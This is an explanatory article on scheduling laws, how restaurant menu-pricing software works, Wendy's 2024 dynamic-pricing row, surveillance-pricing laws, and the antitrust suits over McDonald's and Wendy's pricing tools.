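The fullest evaluation of such a law comes from Seattle. Researchers surveyed hourly workers there and in similar cities without scheduling laws, both before and after the law took effect. They then estimated its effect by subtracting the change elsewhere from the change in Seattle:

effect = (Seattle after − Seattle before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

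If on-call shifts had fallen from 30% to 20% of workers in Seattle and from 30% to 27% elsewhere, the estimate would be a drop of seven percentage points.

*Evaluating the Impacts of the Seattle Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (Schneider, Harknett and Irwin, 2021) gave the first results, comparing 755 Seattle workers surveyed before the law with 624 surveyed shortly after. With samples that small, chance alone could move an estimate by about five percentage points in either direction. A later study used 1,942 surveys from Seattle and 15,747 from elsewhere. According to Equitable Growth, it found that the law cut the share of workers with on-call shifts by seven percentage points, a drop probably too large to be chance. Closing-then-opening shifts also became less common.

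Harknett, Schneider and Irwin found in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* that the workers also reported better sleep, more happiness and less material hardship, but no less psychological distress. The result on distress is only weak evidence against the earlier surveys, which implied that ending on-call shifts would cut distress by 15 points among the workers who had them. If the law spared 7% of workers from on-call shifts, distress in the whole group would fall by about one point, too little for this study to detect.

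If so few workers escaped on-call shifts, the gains in sleep and happiness must have come mainly from something else. Two weeks' notice is a plausible cause, because it can help nearly everyone the law covers. Or something unrelated may have improved in Seattle at the same time. A rise in the local minimum wage, for instance, would reduce hardship and could be mistaken for an effect of the scheduling law.

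CLEAR's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a review for the US Labor Department, classes the study as nonexperimental, meaning that the researchers didn't randomly assign who came under the law. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance*, repeated their analysis with other comparison groups. This is a good check against an unlucky choice of cities, but it can't rule out the effect of some other change that happened only in Seattle. The Emeryville diaries support the findings, because a different team using a different method also found steadier schedules and better sleep. I think the laws probably help the workers they cover, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

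Employers mainly object that the laws will reduce workers' hours. This can happen. Suppose calling in one more person on a busy Friday would bring a restaurant $70 after food and fees, and the shift costs $60 in wages. Without a law, the restaurant gains $10 and a worker gets the shift. If a law adds a $15 premium, the restaurant would lose $5, so it does not call anyone. The laws will eliminate shifts that are barely worth offering, including some that workers would have wanted.

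The loss seems to have been small in Emeryville, where parents' total hours hardly changed. But a rule that makes employers offer hours to current staff first, though meant to help part-timers who want more work, may do so partly by reducing hiring. The diaries would miss this effect because they followed people who already had jobs.

The other objection is that the laws make schedules less flexible, but that depends on who wants the change. New York's workers can still swap shifts, ask for a day off or leave early without their employer owing a premium, as long as someone puts the change in writing. Managers who find this tedious may start refusing requests, which would hurt the students and parents who rely on them. Employers mostly lose the ability to change a worker's week without paying extra.

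## How menu-pricing software works, and the Wendy's reversal

Franchisees still set most fast-food prices for their local market, with help from consultants, Restaurant Business reports. Pricing software does part of the consultants' job by estimating how many customers each price would drive away. Chains can also change prices within seconds at restaurants with digital menu boards. In February 2024 Wendy's told investors it would test dynamic pricing. Twelve days later, after hostile headlines, it said it had no plans to raise prices at busy times.

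### From sales records to a suggested price

The software starts with till records, which show the price and quantity of everything the restaurant has sold. It uses them to estimate **price sensitivity** (or elasticity), the percentage fall in the number sold when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a restaurant sells 300 burgers a week at $7, and 265 after raising the price by 5% to $7.35. The number sold has fallen by 11.7%, so the price sensitivity is 11.7 ÷ 5, or about 2.3.

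Old sales records can mislead because other things change at the same time as the price. If a new office across the road brings in five extra burger buyers that week, the restaurant sells 270 instead of 265 and the estimate drops to 2.0. Sales also vary by chance. Two ordinary weeks with sales of around 300 can easily differ by 24 burgers, which is most of the 35 lost to the price rise.

A price test gives a clearer answer. The chain raises the price at some restaurants, leaves it alone at similar ones and compares the change in sales. Averaging over 100 restaurants shrinks the random difference of 24 burgers to between two and three per restaurant. This is one reason a big chain can test prices much better than an independent restaurant can.

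Even a good test can miss a hungry customer who notices the higher price and pays it today, but goes elsewhere next month, after the test has ended. It can also count a customer who switches from a $7 burger to a $4 one as a lost sale, although the restaurant still gets most of the money.

With an estimate in hand, the software can work out the most profitable price for the restaurant:

*p\** = [*c* / (1 − *f*)] × [*e* / (*e* − 1)]

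| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p\** | The price that earns the restaurant the most |
| *c* | The cost of making one more burger, mostly food |
| *f* | The share of sales that the restaurant pays to the brand owner |
| *e* | Price sensitivity at that price, which must be above 1 |

If a burger costs $3.40 to make and the brand owner takes 15% of sales, the first bracket comes to $4, because the restaurant has to take $4 at the till to be left with $3.40. A price sensitivity of 2.33 makes the second bracket 1.75, and the recommended price is $7. (If *e* is below 1, customers hardly react and the restaurant can keep raising the price until they do.)

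The formula is sensitive to errors in the estimate. With the mistaken estimate of 2.0, the second bracket becomes 2 and the recommended price jumps to $8. Five customers from the new office would have changed the price by a dollar. It is therefore sensible to limit how far the program can move a price at once, and for the owner to check where the estimate came from.

If the owner accepts the recommendation, the new price goes to the till, the menu board and the app. KIRO 7's *McDonald’s sued over alleged AI pricing* (2026) reports that McDonald's, which faces an antitrust suit over its recommendation tool, denies that the tool dictates menu prices.

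### Whose profit the software maximises

A program can estimate price sensitivity perfectly and still recommend a price that hurts the restaurant owner, because the best price for the restaurant owner can differ from the best price for the brand owner. In an invented example, a restaurant sells 1000 − 100*p* burgers a week at a price of *p* dollars. Each burger costs the restaurant $3.40, and the restaurant pays 15% of sales to the brand owner, close to the average that American McDonald's franchisees pay in rent and royalty.

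| One week | Burger at $7 | Burger at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers sold | 300 | 500 |
| Sales | $2,100 | $2,500 |
| Paid to the brand owner | $315 | $375 |
| Cost of the burgers | $1,020 | $1,700 |
| Left for the restaurant | $765 | $425 |

The restaurant earns most at $7, but the brand owner, which is paid out of sales, earns most at $5, where total sales peak. Cutting the price from $7 to $5 earns the brand owner an extra $60 a week and costs the restaurant $340. The table leaves out the additional staff the restaurant would soon need to cook the extra 200 burgers.

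In this example, the two businesses' combined profit would be highest at a price of $6.70, at $1,089. It would be $1,080 at the franchisee's preferred price of $7 and $800 at the brand owner's preferred price of $5.

A brand owner can fairly reply that one restaurant's prices affect the others. Restaurant Business reports that social media posts about the most extreme prices in the country have damaged the reputation of fast-food chains generally. A franchisee who charges $7 keeps the whole benefit, while franchisees in the next town share the bad publicity. The invented figures leave this out. It gives headquarters a reason to want prices somewhat below what each franchisee would choose alone, though it doesn't justify $5.

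A franchisee can't tell from a recommended price whether the software chose it to maximise sales or the restaurant's profit. A company could honestly describe either kind of price as optimal.

### Prices that vary by restaurant, by hour and by customer

| What the price depends on | Familiar example | What the software needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant | A burger costs more at an airport | Sales, costs and competitors' prices at that location |
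| The time of day | Happy hour, lunch specials | Sales by hour |
| The customer | A coupon that appears in one person's app | That person's purchases, location or other details |

Fast-food prices normally vary by restaurant. Bars and restaurants have also offered cheaper drinks and meals at quiet times for generations, without software. Those discounts are the same for everyone who comes in at a given time, whereas under personalised pricing two people in the same queue can pay different amounts.

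Computers have made all of this easier. Yum Brands is among the companies turning to AI for help with pricing, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Inside McDonald's push to have AI price your Big Mac* (2026), which carried a Reuters investigation. Wendy's and Burger King said they do not use AI in pricing decisions.

The invented restaurant shows why a chain would want to change its prices during the day. Suppose people at the lunch and dinner rush buy 600 − 50*p* burgers a week and people in the quiet hours buy 400 − 50*p*, which adds up to the same 1000 − 100*p* as before. The rush customers are less sensitive to price, perhaps because they have half an hour for lunch and nowhere else to go.

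| Prices | Burgers at the rush | Burgers in quiet hours | Left for the restaurant | Paid to the brand owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 all day | 250 | 50 | $765 | $315 |
| $7 at the rush, $6 in quiet hours | 250 | 100 | $807.50 | $352.50 |
| $8 at the rush, $6 in quiet hours | 200 | 100 | $850 | $330 |

Changing both prices raises the restaurant's profit by $85, or 11%. Half of that comes from the quiet-hour discount, which raises nobody's price. The other half comes from charging 200 rush customers an extra dollar and losing 50 others. The brand owner does better with the discount alone. In a real restaurant, some rush customers would come later instead, which would also shorten the queue.

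### What Wendy's announced and what the press reported

On 15 February 2024, less than two weeks after taking over Wendy's, Kirk Tanner told investors that the company would spend about $20 million to put digital menu boards in all its company-run American restaurants by the end of 2025, according to Insider Monkey's *The Wendy's Company (NASDAQ:WEN) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). It would spend another $10 million over two years to improve the boards across the whole chain. Tanner expected the boards to make orders more accurate, help the crew and sell more extras.

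Wendy's then caused the trouble by saying it would start testing "more enhanced features like dynamic pricing and day part offerings" as early as 2025, along with menu changes and sales suggestions made with AI. (A day part is a period of the trading day, such as breakfast.) Tanner hoped that results from the company's own restaurants would persuade franchisees to buy the boards too.

Nation's Restaurant News reported the planned test the same day, along with the news that Wendy's would spend $55 million advertising breakfast. The row began almost two weeks later. An Associated Press story, carried by WHYY as *Burger chain Wendy's looking to test surge pricing at restaurants*, equated dynamic pricing with surge pricing, Uber's well-known practice of raising fares at busy times. On 27 February, Rogelberg (2024) warned customers in *Wendy's is going to implement Uber-style surge pricing for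 your Baconator* that prices might change several times a day.

| | Tanner, 15 February | Press coverage, late February |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A test | Some stories said a test, and one headline said Wendy's was "going to implement" it |
| Name | Dynamic pricing | Surge pricing |
| Direction | Not stated | Prices that move with demand, as Uber's do |
| Use of AI | Menu changes and sales suggestions | Surge pricing "with the help of AI" |

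Late that Tuesday, Wendy's said in a statement that some reports had misconstrued its remarks as a plan to raise prices when demand is highest, and that it "would not raise prices when our customers are visiting us most". It said the boards would let it change the display of featured items and offer discounts more easily, particularly at slower times of day. Fortune (2024) reported the clarification and acknowledged that its own coverage had helped prompt it.

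The morning after the statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Wendy's of "price gouging plain and simple", Fortune (2024) reported. A Wendy's spokesperson told the magazine that the company had never used the phrase "surge pricing" and did not plan to introduce the practice.

Wendy's was right about the phrase, but its statement did not mention dynamic pricing, which Tanner had plainly said the company would test. The closest his prepared remarks came to describing a changing display of featured items was "AI-enabled menu changes". He may have meant what the company later described, since cutting prices in the afternoon is a form of dynamic pricing. He may also have meant prices that rise as well as fall, which is the usual meaning of the term. Reporters who assumed the usual meaning had a reasonable basis for it, but they presented a guess about an untried feature as a decision. Nation's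 Restaurant News wrote that the remarks had become "generously skewed".

In 2026 Wendy's told Reuters that it had not implemented the system, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It is unclear whether the company cancelled a test or never planned one. No customer appears to have paid a surge price for a Wendy's burger, so the episode is evidence of how people react to the idea, not of how well the software would have worked.

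### Why customers object

Warren complained that lunch could cost more "even if the cost to Wendy's stays exactly the same". People had made much the same complaint to researchers forty years earlier. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), interviewers telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver, described something a business had done, and asked whether it was fair. About 100 to 160 people answered each question below.

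| What the business did | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A shop raises snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 82% |
| A grocer who paid 30 cents more for lettuce charges 30 cents more | 21% |
| In a shortage, a car dealer charges $200 above the list price | 71% |
| In a shortage, a car dealer ends a $200 discount and charges the list price | 42% |
| A grocery chain charges 5% more in the one town where it has no competitor | 76% |
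| A landlord adds $40 to the rent after learning that the tenant's new job is nearby | 91% |

Kahneman and colleagues explained the pattern with a principle they called **dual entitlement**. Customers feel entitled to the usual price, and they accept that the business is entitled to its usual profit. A grocer may therefore pass on a higher cost, but the hardware shop may not charge more for shovels that cost it the same as the day before just because people need them more. Most people also thought it unfair for a popular restaurant to add $5 to a Saturday-night reservation, even though a table there is not a necessity.

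Both car dealers raised the price by $200, but far fewer people objected when the increase came from removing a discount. Wendy's could use the same difference. A burger that costs $7 at lunch and $6 in the afternoon can be listed at $7 with an afternoon discount or at $6 with a lunch surcharge. Customers pay the same either way, but the surcharge gives lunch customers a grievance. The February statement moved from the surcharge to the discount, which brings in half the extra profit in the invented example.

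The surcharge might well bring in nothing. At $8 the restaurant keeps $3.40 on each burger, so it loses the $42.50 it gains by charging more at the rush if 13 of the 200 remaining customers, about one in fifteen, are annoyed enough to eat elsewhere. In the telephone survey, 68% of people said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if theirs raised its prices while its competitor was temporarily shut. That is easy to say on the telephone, and most of them probably wouldn't bother. But if even a tenth of them did the same to a fast-food chain with a rival across the road, the surcharge would lose money.

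A smaller surcharge may not help much either. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a grocery chain charging 5%, 10% or 15% more in the town without a competitor, and the answers hardly differed.

Hotel guests may accept higher rates in busy weeks because they have had decades to get used to them. The usual price is whatever people are used to, and the researchers thought that terms that seem unfair at first can become normal in time. Even so, resort and ski hotels in the 1980s tended to charge less at the peak than they could have, and turned guests away. One explanation in the trade was that "if you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March."

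Fast-food customers have learned that a burger costs the same at noon as at three. People also minded a price rise less when competitors had already made one, which puts the first chain to raise prices at a disadvantage. If several chains brought in lunchtime prices and kept them for some years, the anger might fade.

The surveys are old, come from two Canadian cities, and used hypothetical shops. With samples of this size, each percentage could be off by seven or eight points. These limits matter little for a gap as wide as the one between the shovel and lettuce answers, and the reaction to Wendy's in 2024 fits the pattern closely. The surveys are a weaker guide to how many people would stop buying.

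### Personalised prices and price tests

The landlord's extra $40 drew the most objections of any case in the table. It is also the closest to personalised pricing, because the landlord used a fact about one person to infer that they would tolerate paying more.

In fast food, personalised pricing usually means a discount. It is most common in apps and loyalty programmes, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On the call that caused the surge-pricing row, Tanner also said that Wendy's would use machine learning on customer data to personalise more of what it offers loyalty members. A McDonald's executive told investors in 2023 that discounts would become "less broad-based and more personalized", according to *Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026) by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that wants McDonald's to scrap its pricing engine.

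The same group describes how an ordering app could notice that someone tends to come in on payday and withhold their usual coupon that day. If the burger is $7 and the coupon takes off $2, the customer pays $2 more than usual, just as they would with a surcharge. Customers would see a surcharge on the menu board but not a withheld coupon. The example is hypothetical and does not establish that McDonald's does this.

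A chain can also get into trouble by testing prices. In December 2025 the grocery-delivery company Instacart stopped using AI tools that had shown different shoppers different prices for the same groceries, IT Brief New Zealand reports. The limited test ended after a study made it public and shoppers and lawmakers complained. Instacart said it would never use personal information to set the price of an item.

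That promise may not reassure people much. A company can test prices without knowing anything about its customers by assigning the prices at random, and a shopper who gets the higher price still pays more than a neighbour for the same eggs. A restaurant chain can avoid this by testing one restaurant against another, so that everyone in the queue pays the same, but it would need more restaurants to get an equally precise answer.

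New York was the first state to require companies to disclose personalised prices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act on 9 May 2025, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and it took effect that November. A business that sets a price with an algorithm that uses a customer's personal data must print beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation, according to Melcher, Culp and Jones in *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*. Insurers, some banks and certain subscription prices are exempt. One of the attorney general's examples of personalised pricing was hotel guests paying more for a room if they booked from a wealthy postcode.

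The Act would probably not have applied to the plan that got Wendy's into trouble, because a lunchtime price that is the same for everybody uses no one's personal data. App coupons are harder to classify, since the Act defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device. Proskauer, another law firm, thinks much depends on how broadly the attorney general reads the words "uses personal data". The notice doesn't have to tell customers which data the company used or whether they are paying more or less than other people.

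Lawmakers have since moved from disclosure towards bans. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would largely prohibit personalised pricing but keep electronic price tags legal (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). On 12 November the New York City Council voted 44–5 for a ban, weeks after Seattle adopted one (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). At that maximum, a chain that made an extra dollar on each personalised sale would lose money if it were fined for more than one sale in a thousand.

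For restaurants, the important question is how the bills would affect coupons. The Business Council of New York State says the state bill would stop companies from offering certain discounts to particular customers, and it has started a six-figure campaign against the bill. *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026) reported on 19 November that the attorney general's office, which helped to write the bill, disputes that reading. Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it. The city's bill exempts loyalty programmes and discounts that are "legitimate and transparent". Officials enforcing it would face an awkward case if a chain listed its burger at $9, a price that hardly anyone pays, and sent almost every customer a different coupon.

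## McDonald's pricing engine and the antitrust suit

McDonald's gives its American franchisees software that recommends a price for each item at each restaurant, and says using it is optional. In a Reuters investigation published on 29 September 2026, several owners said the company had pressed them to use it. Three days later a customer sued McDonald's for price-fixing. Much of the argument is about how freely an owner can ignore a recommendation.

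### What the engine does

Reuters drew on screenshots of the pricing system from August and interviews with nine people who knew the company's pricing strategy first-hand, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Machine-learning programs analyse millions of transactions a day from nearly 14,000 restaurants. They generate what McDonald's calls "the optimal price" for every item at each restaurant, including the Big Mac and the discounted coffee for senior citizens.

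Owners see the results in an online portal. One screen showed the message "Your restaurant is showing MEDIUM SENSITIVITY to Price", with local customers' willingness to pay listed as one of the reasons. The label is a coarse version of the price sensitivity in the earlier formula. Sensitivities of 2.33 and 2.0 might both count as medium, so an owner who sees only the label couldn't tell which one applied, even though they led to best prices a dollar apart.

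The portal also shows prices from the online menus of nearby competitors, including Wendy's and Burger King. Any owner could look those up, but sales at the other McDonald's across town are normally known only to its owner and the company.

Three franchisees told Reuters that the engine had widened the price gaps between restaurants, even between neighbourhoods in the same area. In September its reporters found a Big Mac listed in the McDonald's app at $5.69 at one restaurant in Fresno, California, and $6.89 at another two miles away. They could not confirm whether the engine caused the gap. McDonald's said that costs and other factors vary, and that restaurants a few miles apart can be in distinct markets.

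Small differences in estimated price sensitivity could produce a gap like that. McDonald's runs both Fresno restaurants itself, so no franchisee set either price and no royalty is deducted from sales. If a Big Mac cost $3.40 to make, like the invented burger, the formula would recommend $5.67 where the price sensitivity is 2.5 and $6.80 where it is 2.0. Customers at the more expensive restaurant may really be less sensitive to price, or a few unusual weeks may have skewed the program's estimates.

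The engine's age matters to the lawsuit, but accounts of it differ. Durbin reports that McDonald's told the Associated Press it had used an AI-enhanced pricing tool for more than a decade, and had collected data and recommended prices long before that. Reuters dates some form of the tool to at least 2019. Both can be true if the company later rebuilt the tool.

Some franchisees said the engine proposed large price increases during the pandemic and the inflation that followed. In recent months its recommendations have been more cautious and have sometimes included cuts, which has caused the same conflict with headquarters as in the burger example.

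### Pressure on owners

Five restaurant owners told Reuters that McDonald's had pressured them to use the pricing tools. A franchisee document from June 2026 showed that the company keeps detailed records of when owners don't follow the tools' recommendations. Since January, McDonald's standards have required owners to be "constructively engaging with McDonald's approved Pricing Consultant and Tools".

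That wording comes from a standard on value that McDonald's announced in December 2025 for the United States and its biggest foreign markets. Restaurant Business reports that the company assesses whether owners use its pricing tools, how they work with pricing consultants, whether they support national promotions, and how the business performs. It also considers local circumstances. The messages to owners gave few details about enforcement, but an owner's scores on the standards affect whether McDonald's will renew the franchise. In August 2026 Kempczinski told investors that "pricing non-compliance" was part of franchisee reviews, according to the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative.

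"Constructively engaging" is vague enough that an owner who reads every recommendation and rejects most of them for good reasons might pass or fail, depending on who does the scoring. Restaurant Business' *With its new value standard, McDonald's makes another big change* quotes a message to members from the National Owners Association, an independent group of McDonald's franchisees. The association feared that grading would be subjective and that owners in expensive areas would have to cut prices "below sustainable levels".

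That second fear is reasonable because rents can reach 18% of sales or more. In the invented example, an owner who hands over 15% of sales makes the most profit with a $7 burger. With the same customers and food costs, an owner who hands over 20% makes the most profit at $7.44. A reviewer comparing the two would conclude that the second owner charges too much, even though the difference comes from the rent McDonald's set.

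Jim Lewis, a former franchisee, thought the company was right to protect its reputation for value but said "they're trying to control it from Chicago". An independent franchisee group has since written a Franchisee Bill of Rights that claims the right to set prices without fear of retaliation, according to Business Report's *Franchise owners push back on McDonald's value pricing*.

McDonald's says nothing has changed. It calls the portal "a tool, not a mandate", meant to help franchisees offer value and make informed decisions. "AI does not set menu prices at McDonald's restaurants – McDonald's franchisees do," it told the Associated Press, adding that the tools do not automate, coordinate or fix prices. A spokesman said the company only provides "the context of what's going on" and has no way to affect a restaurant's menu prices. McDonald's also denies setting prices by what an individual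 customer will pay, and accuses Reuters of trying to make a standard business practice look controversial.

Before the investigation, Joe Erlinger, president of McDonald's USA, had already said in an open letter that franchisees set the prices in the 95% of restaurants they run, according to Axios' *McDonald's* (2024).

The best evidence for this defence is that many owners do say no. In August 2026 Kempczinski told investors that only 60% of American restaurants were offering the company's proposed menu of ten items for under $3, which left about 5,500 that were not. He said the company could not just "flip the switch" and had to talk to its franchisees.

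But those owners were refusing to charge less. An owner may resist a discount and still welcome a recommendation to charge more, so the 60% is weak evidence of how owners respond to recommended price increases. The spokesman's claim that McDonald's has no way to affect menu prices is also too strong. A company that records departures from its recommendations and decides who may renew has some influence, even if thousands of owners still resist it.

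### The $18 Big Mac meal

In 2023 a McDonald's at a Connecticut turnpike stop charged about $18 for a Big Mac meal. People shared the price online, and it became a symbol of expensive fast food. The following year, McDonald's said its ten-piece McNuggets meal cost $9.19 on average nationwide, about half as much.

Franchisee George Michell says McDonald's pricing tools suggested the price, but Reuters could not establish what they had recommended. He makes the claim in a lawsuit alleging that the company tried to push him out of the franchise system for discriminatory reasons. McDonald's disputes the suit and says Michell repeatedly breached his franchise agreements. The case continues, though courts have dismissed breach-of-contract claims.

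Restaurant Business describes what sounds like the same suit but doesn't name the franchisee. According to that owner, McDonald's complained that the restaurant did not use advisers to set its prices and raised them too aggressively. If the owner is Michell, each side is blaming the other for the same prices. Both could be partly right, since a consultant's advice can differ from a program's recommendation, and an owner can follow one and ignore the other.

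Michell said in a December filing that the price "caused no loss of sales" at the restaurant. That is plausible at a turnpike stop, where drivers would have to leave the road to find another burger. It would also explain how a program could recommend such a price without malfunctioning. A recommendation based only on one restaurant's sales would reflect the customers still paying $18, but not the people in other states who saw the photograph and decided that McDonald's had become a rip-off.

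A record of the recommendation for that meal, on the day Michell set the price, would settle much of this.

### The class action

Michael Thomas, a regular McDonald's customer in DeKalb, Illinois, noticed that prices differed between the restaurants near his home. On 2 October 2026 he sued the company in federal court in Chicago, asking to represent potentially millions of customers, according to Reuters' *McDonald's hit with U.S. class action alleging AI-powered menu price-fixing* (2026).

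*McDonald's class action alleges company used AI to fix franchise menu prices* (Richards, 2026) describes Thomas's four claims. Two fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, one for fixing prices and one for pooling competitors' sales data. The other two fall under Illinois law. Thomas wants triple damages, refunds and an order ending the arrangement. A 1% overcharge on American franchisees' 2023 sales of $49.9 billion would be about $500 million a year, or $1.5 billion once tripled.

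Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade. A company that charges high prices on its own does not break it. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal regardless of the reasons for it. They are more lenient towards agreements between a supplier and the shops that sell its goods, and weigh the harm to competition against any benefit. So Thomas has to show more than high prices. He argues that the franchisees compete with one another, that the engine pools data they would otherwise keep private, that they follow its recommendations, and that customers pay more as a result.

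### Whether the restaurants compete

A company cannot conspire with itself, so the 5% of American restaurants that McDonald's runs, including the two in Fresno, could not form a conspiracy on their own. Franchisees are separate businesses, and sharing a brand doesn't make them one firm. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that National Football League teams could conspire with one another over licensing even though they belong to the same league.

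McDonald's gives its franchisees no exclusive territories, according to Thomas, so two owners can compete for the same customers. The company's legal terms for its pricing portal warn that restaurant owners "may be competitors" and that using the portal could attract antitrust scrutiny.

The company has fought over a similar point before. PYMNTS reported that Judge Jorge Alonso, in Chicago, refused to dismiss a suit by Leinani Deslandes, who had worked for a McDonald's franchise in Florida. She argued that company-run and franchised restaurants compete for staff, and that their agreements not to hire one another's workers kept pay down. Alonso later referred to the restaurant where she had hoped to work as a "rival McDonald's outlet" (*Deslandes v. McDonald's USA, LLC*, N.D. Ill.). He eventually ruled for McDonald's, but a federal appeals court revived the case in 2023. The suit concerned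 competition for workers rather than customers, but restaurants close enough to share workers are often close enough to share customers too.

Thomas's proposed class covers the whole country, which would force him to deal with thousands of local markets. A McDonald's in Fresno does not compete with one in DeKalb, and many small towns have only one McDonald's. The company's explanation for the Fresno prices also helps its defense, because if restaurants two miles apart really belong to distinct markets, their owners barely compete with each other.

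### Pooled sales data

McDonald's requires franchisees to use its point-of-sale system, and Thomas alleges that this sends each restaurant's sales data to the company for the engine to use. A franchisor has an ordinary reason to see sales totals because it collects a percentage of them. But competing businesses would not normally share more sensitive figures, such as how many Quarter Pounders each restaurant sold at each price.

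Sharing such data is not automatically illegal. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that exchanges of price information between competitors can sometimes make a market work better, so courts look at the effects. What an owner can see should also matter. Two owners could watch each other closely if the portal displayed a neighbour's sales, but if it displays only a recommendation, neither learns the other's figures, even though the data still affects the price.

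The data could raise prices even then. Suppose that when one McDonald's raises its price, one in ten of the customers it loses goes to another McDonald's nearby. A restaurant that raises its price alone loses those customers, so its price sensitivity is 2.33 and its best price is $7. If both restaurants raise their prices together, those customers have no cheaper McDonald's to switch to, so the sensitivity falls to 2.1 and the formula gives a price of $7.64.

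A program could arrive at $7.64 without anyone intending it if most of its data came from periods when neighbouring restaurants raised prices at the same time. It would arrive at $7 if McDonald's tested increases at one restaurant at a time. McDonald's has not explained publicly how its engine treats neighbouring restaurants, and this is probably the most useful technical fact the lawsuit could bring out.

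Reuters describes a wave of American class actions over algorithms that allegedly coordinate prices for hotel rooms and apartments. The hotel cases usually involve rival companies that use the same program from an outside supplier. Each can say that it bought the software separately and remained free to ignore it. McDonald's franchisees are less free, because McDonald's provides the software and also controls their franchise renewals. But unlike rival hotels, they have a shared brand to protect, so McDonald's can argue that reasonable prices across the chain help every owner compete with Burger King.

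### Following the recommendations

American law gives companies wide latitude to recommend prices. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a supplier acting on its own may announce the prices it wants and stop dealing with shops that charge other prices. In 2007 it held that even an agreement between a supplier and a shop on a minimum price is not automatically illegal. If McDonald's pressured each owner separately, the court would apply the test more lenient to McDonald's. For the strict test to apply, Thomas needs evidence that owners were acting together, for example that each accepted a higher price because the software indicated that nearby owners were doing the same.

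One of his allegations would help with that. According to Richards, Thomas alleges that the tool recommends raising an item's price when 30% or more of stores have raised it. In a city with ten McDonald's restaurants, three owners might raise the price of fries because their rents went up. The tool would then suggest the same increase to the other seven, whose rents had not changed. Richards does not specify whether the 30% refers to nearby restaurants or to the whole country. But owners have always copied nearby restaurants' prices, which is legal when each owner decides independently, so Thomas would still need to show that they had stopped deciding independently.

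How often owners accept the recommendations is disputed. Groundwork Collaborative reports that McDonald's executives told investors in October 2022 and December 2023 that take-up was "very strong" and "high". Companies tend to tell investors that their tools work, and a high acceptance rate might mean only that the recommendations were sensible.

McDonald's probably has the figures that would decide this, because it logs departures from the recommendations. If owners charged the recommended price for 95% of items, the claim that the recommendations are optional would look weak, but if they did so for only 50%, a nationwide conspiracy would be hard to believe. The records might also show whether owners who often departed from the recommendations later lost renewals.

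### Whether the engine raised prices

McDonald's says its average menu prices rose about 40% between 2019 and 2024 because of rising costs. Thomas links the increase to the engine, which he says began operating after McDonald's bought the AI company Dynamic Yield for $300 million in 2019. He also cites annual reports that attribute profit growth to strategic price increases.

| Average US price | 2019 | 2024 | Increase |
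|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Pounder with cheese | $4.49 | $5.39 | 20% |
| Big Mac | $4.39 | $5.29 | 21% |
| Egg McMuffin | $3.49 | $4.29 | 23% |
| Ten-piece McNuggets meal | $7.19 | $9.19 | 28% |

These figures come from McDonald's, which chose the items to rebut a rumour that the Big Mac had doubled in price. All four rose by much less than 40%, so other items must have risen by more. The Quarter Pounder that Thomas usually orders went up by half the average.

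The dates are a problem for Thomas. If McDonald's used an AI-enhanced tool for more than a decade, as it told the Associated Press, it had the tool for several years before prices jumped, and the jump coincided with the pandemic and a surge in food and labour costs. He could reply that the engine changed in 2019, or that inflation made customers more willing to accept the increases it recommended. The National Restaurant Association estimates that restaurants in general raised their menu prices by about 36% between 2019 and 2026. McDonald's seems to have raised its own faster, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

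McDonald's motives also fit the theory badly. The company usually gains from lower prices than its owners would choose, and its new value standard exists to restrain them, so it would be an odd organiser of a scheme to overcharge. It could still have pushed prices up for a time, when customers seemed willing to pay. Some owners recall large recommended increases during the pandemic, which supports that possibility. Jill McDonald, who then ran the company's international markets, told investors in 2023 that its tools gave it the "ability to price at a level that the consumer will accept".

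The logs would allow a better test than national averages. An economist could compare owners who usually accepted the recommendations with nearby owners who usually didn't, and see whose prices rose more after allowing for rent and wages. The comparison would be imperfect because owners who wanted higher prices anyway would accept more of the increases.

The public evidence gives Thomas good grounds for saying that McDonald's influences prices and that some of its restaurants compete. He has much less evidence that the owners agreed with one another or that the pricing engine, rather than costs, raised the price of his lunch. Claims Journal's *Wendy's Hit With US Class Action Over Menu Pricing* (2026) mentioned his case on 25 November but reported no ruling.

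### The suit against Wendy's

On 23 November 2026 Andy Garcia, a Californian who eats at Wendy's at least once a week, brought a similar case in federal court in Maryland against the chain and NCR Voyix, which supplies its Aloha point-of-sale software. He alleges that Wendy's makes franchisees use Aloha, uses their sales data to recommend prices, and tracks who follows the recommendations, according to Daily Voice's *Wendy's Accused Of Menu Price-Fixing Scheme In New Lawsuit* (2026). He claims Wendy's acts as a "common decisionmaker" for 5,546 franchised restaurants and 423 of its own. He says the arrangement began as early as 2016, and he seeks damages for purchases since the start of 2022.

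Wendy's and NCR Voyix did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the suit. Wendy's had earlier told Reuters that it does not use AI in pricing decisions, but that would not defeat Garcia's claim, because pooling competitors' sales figures and pressing those competitors to charge a recommended price could break the law even if a person worked out the price with a spreadsheet.

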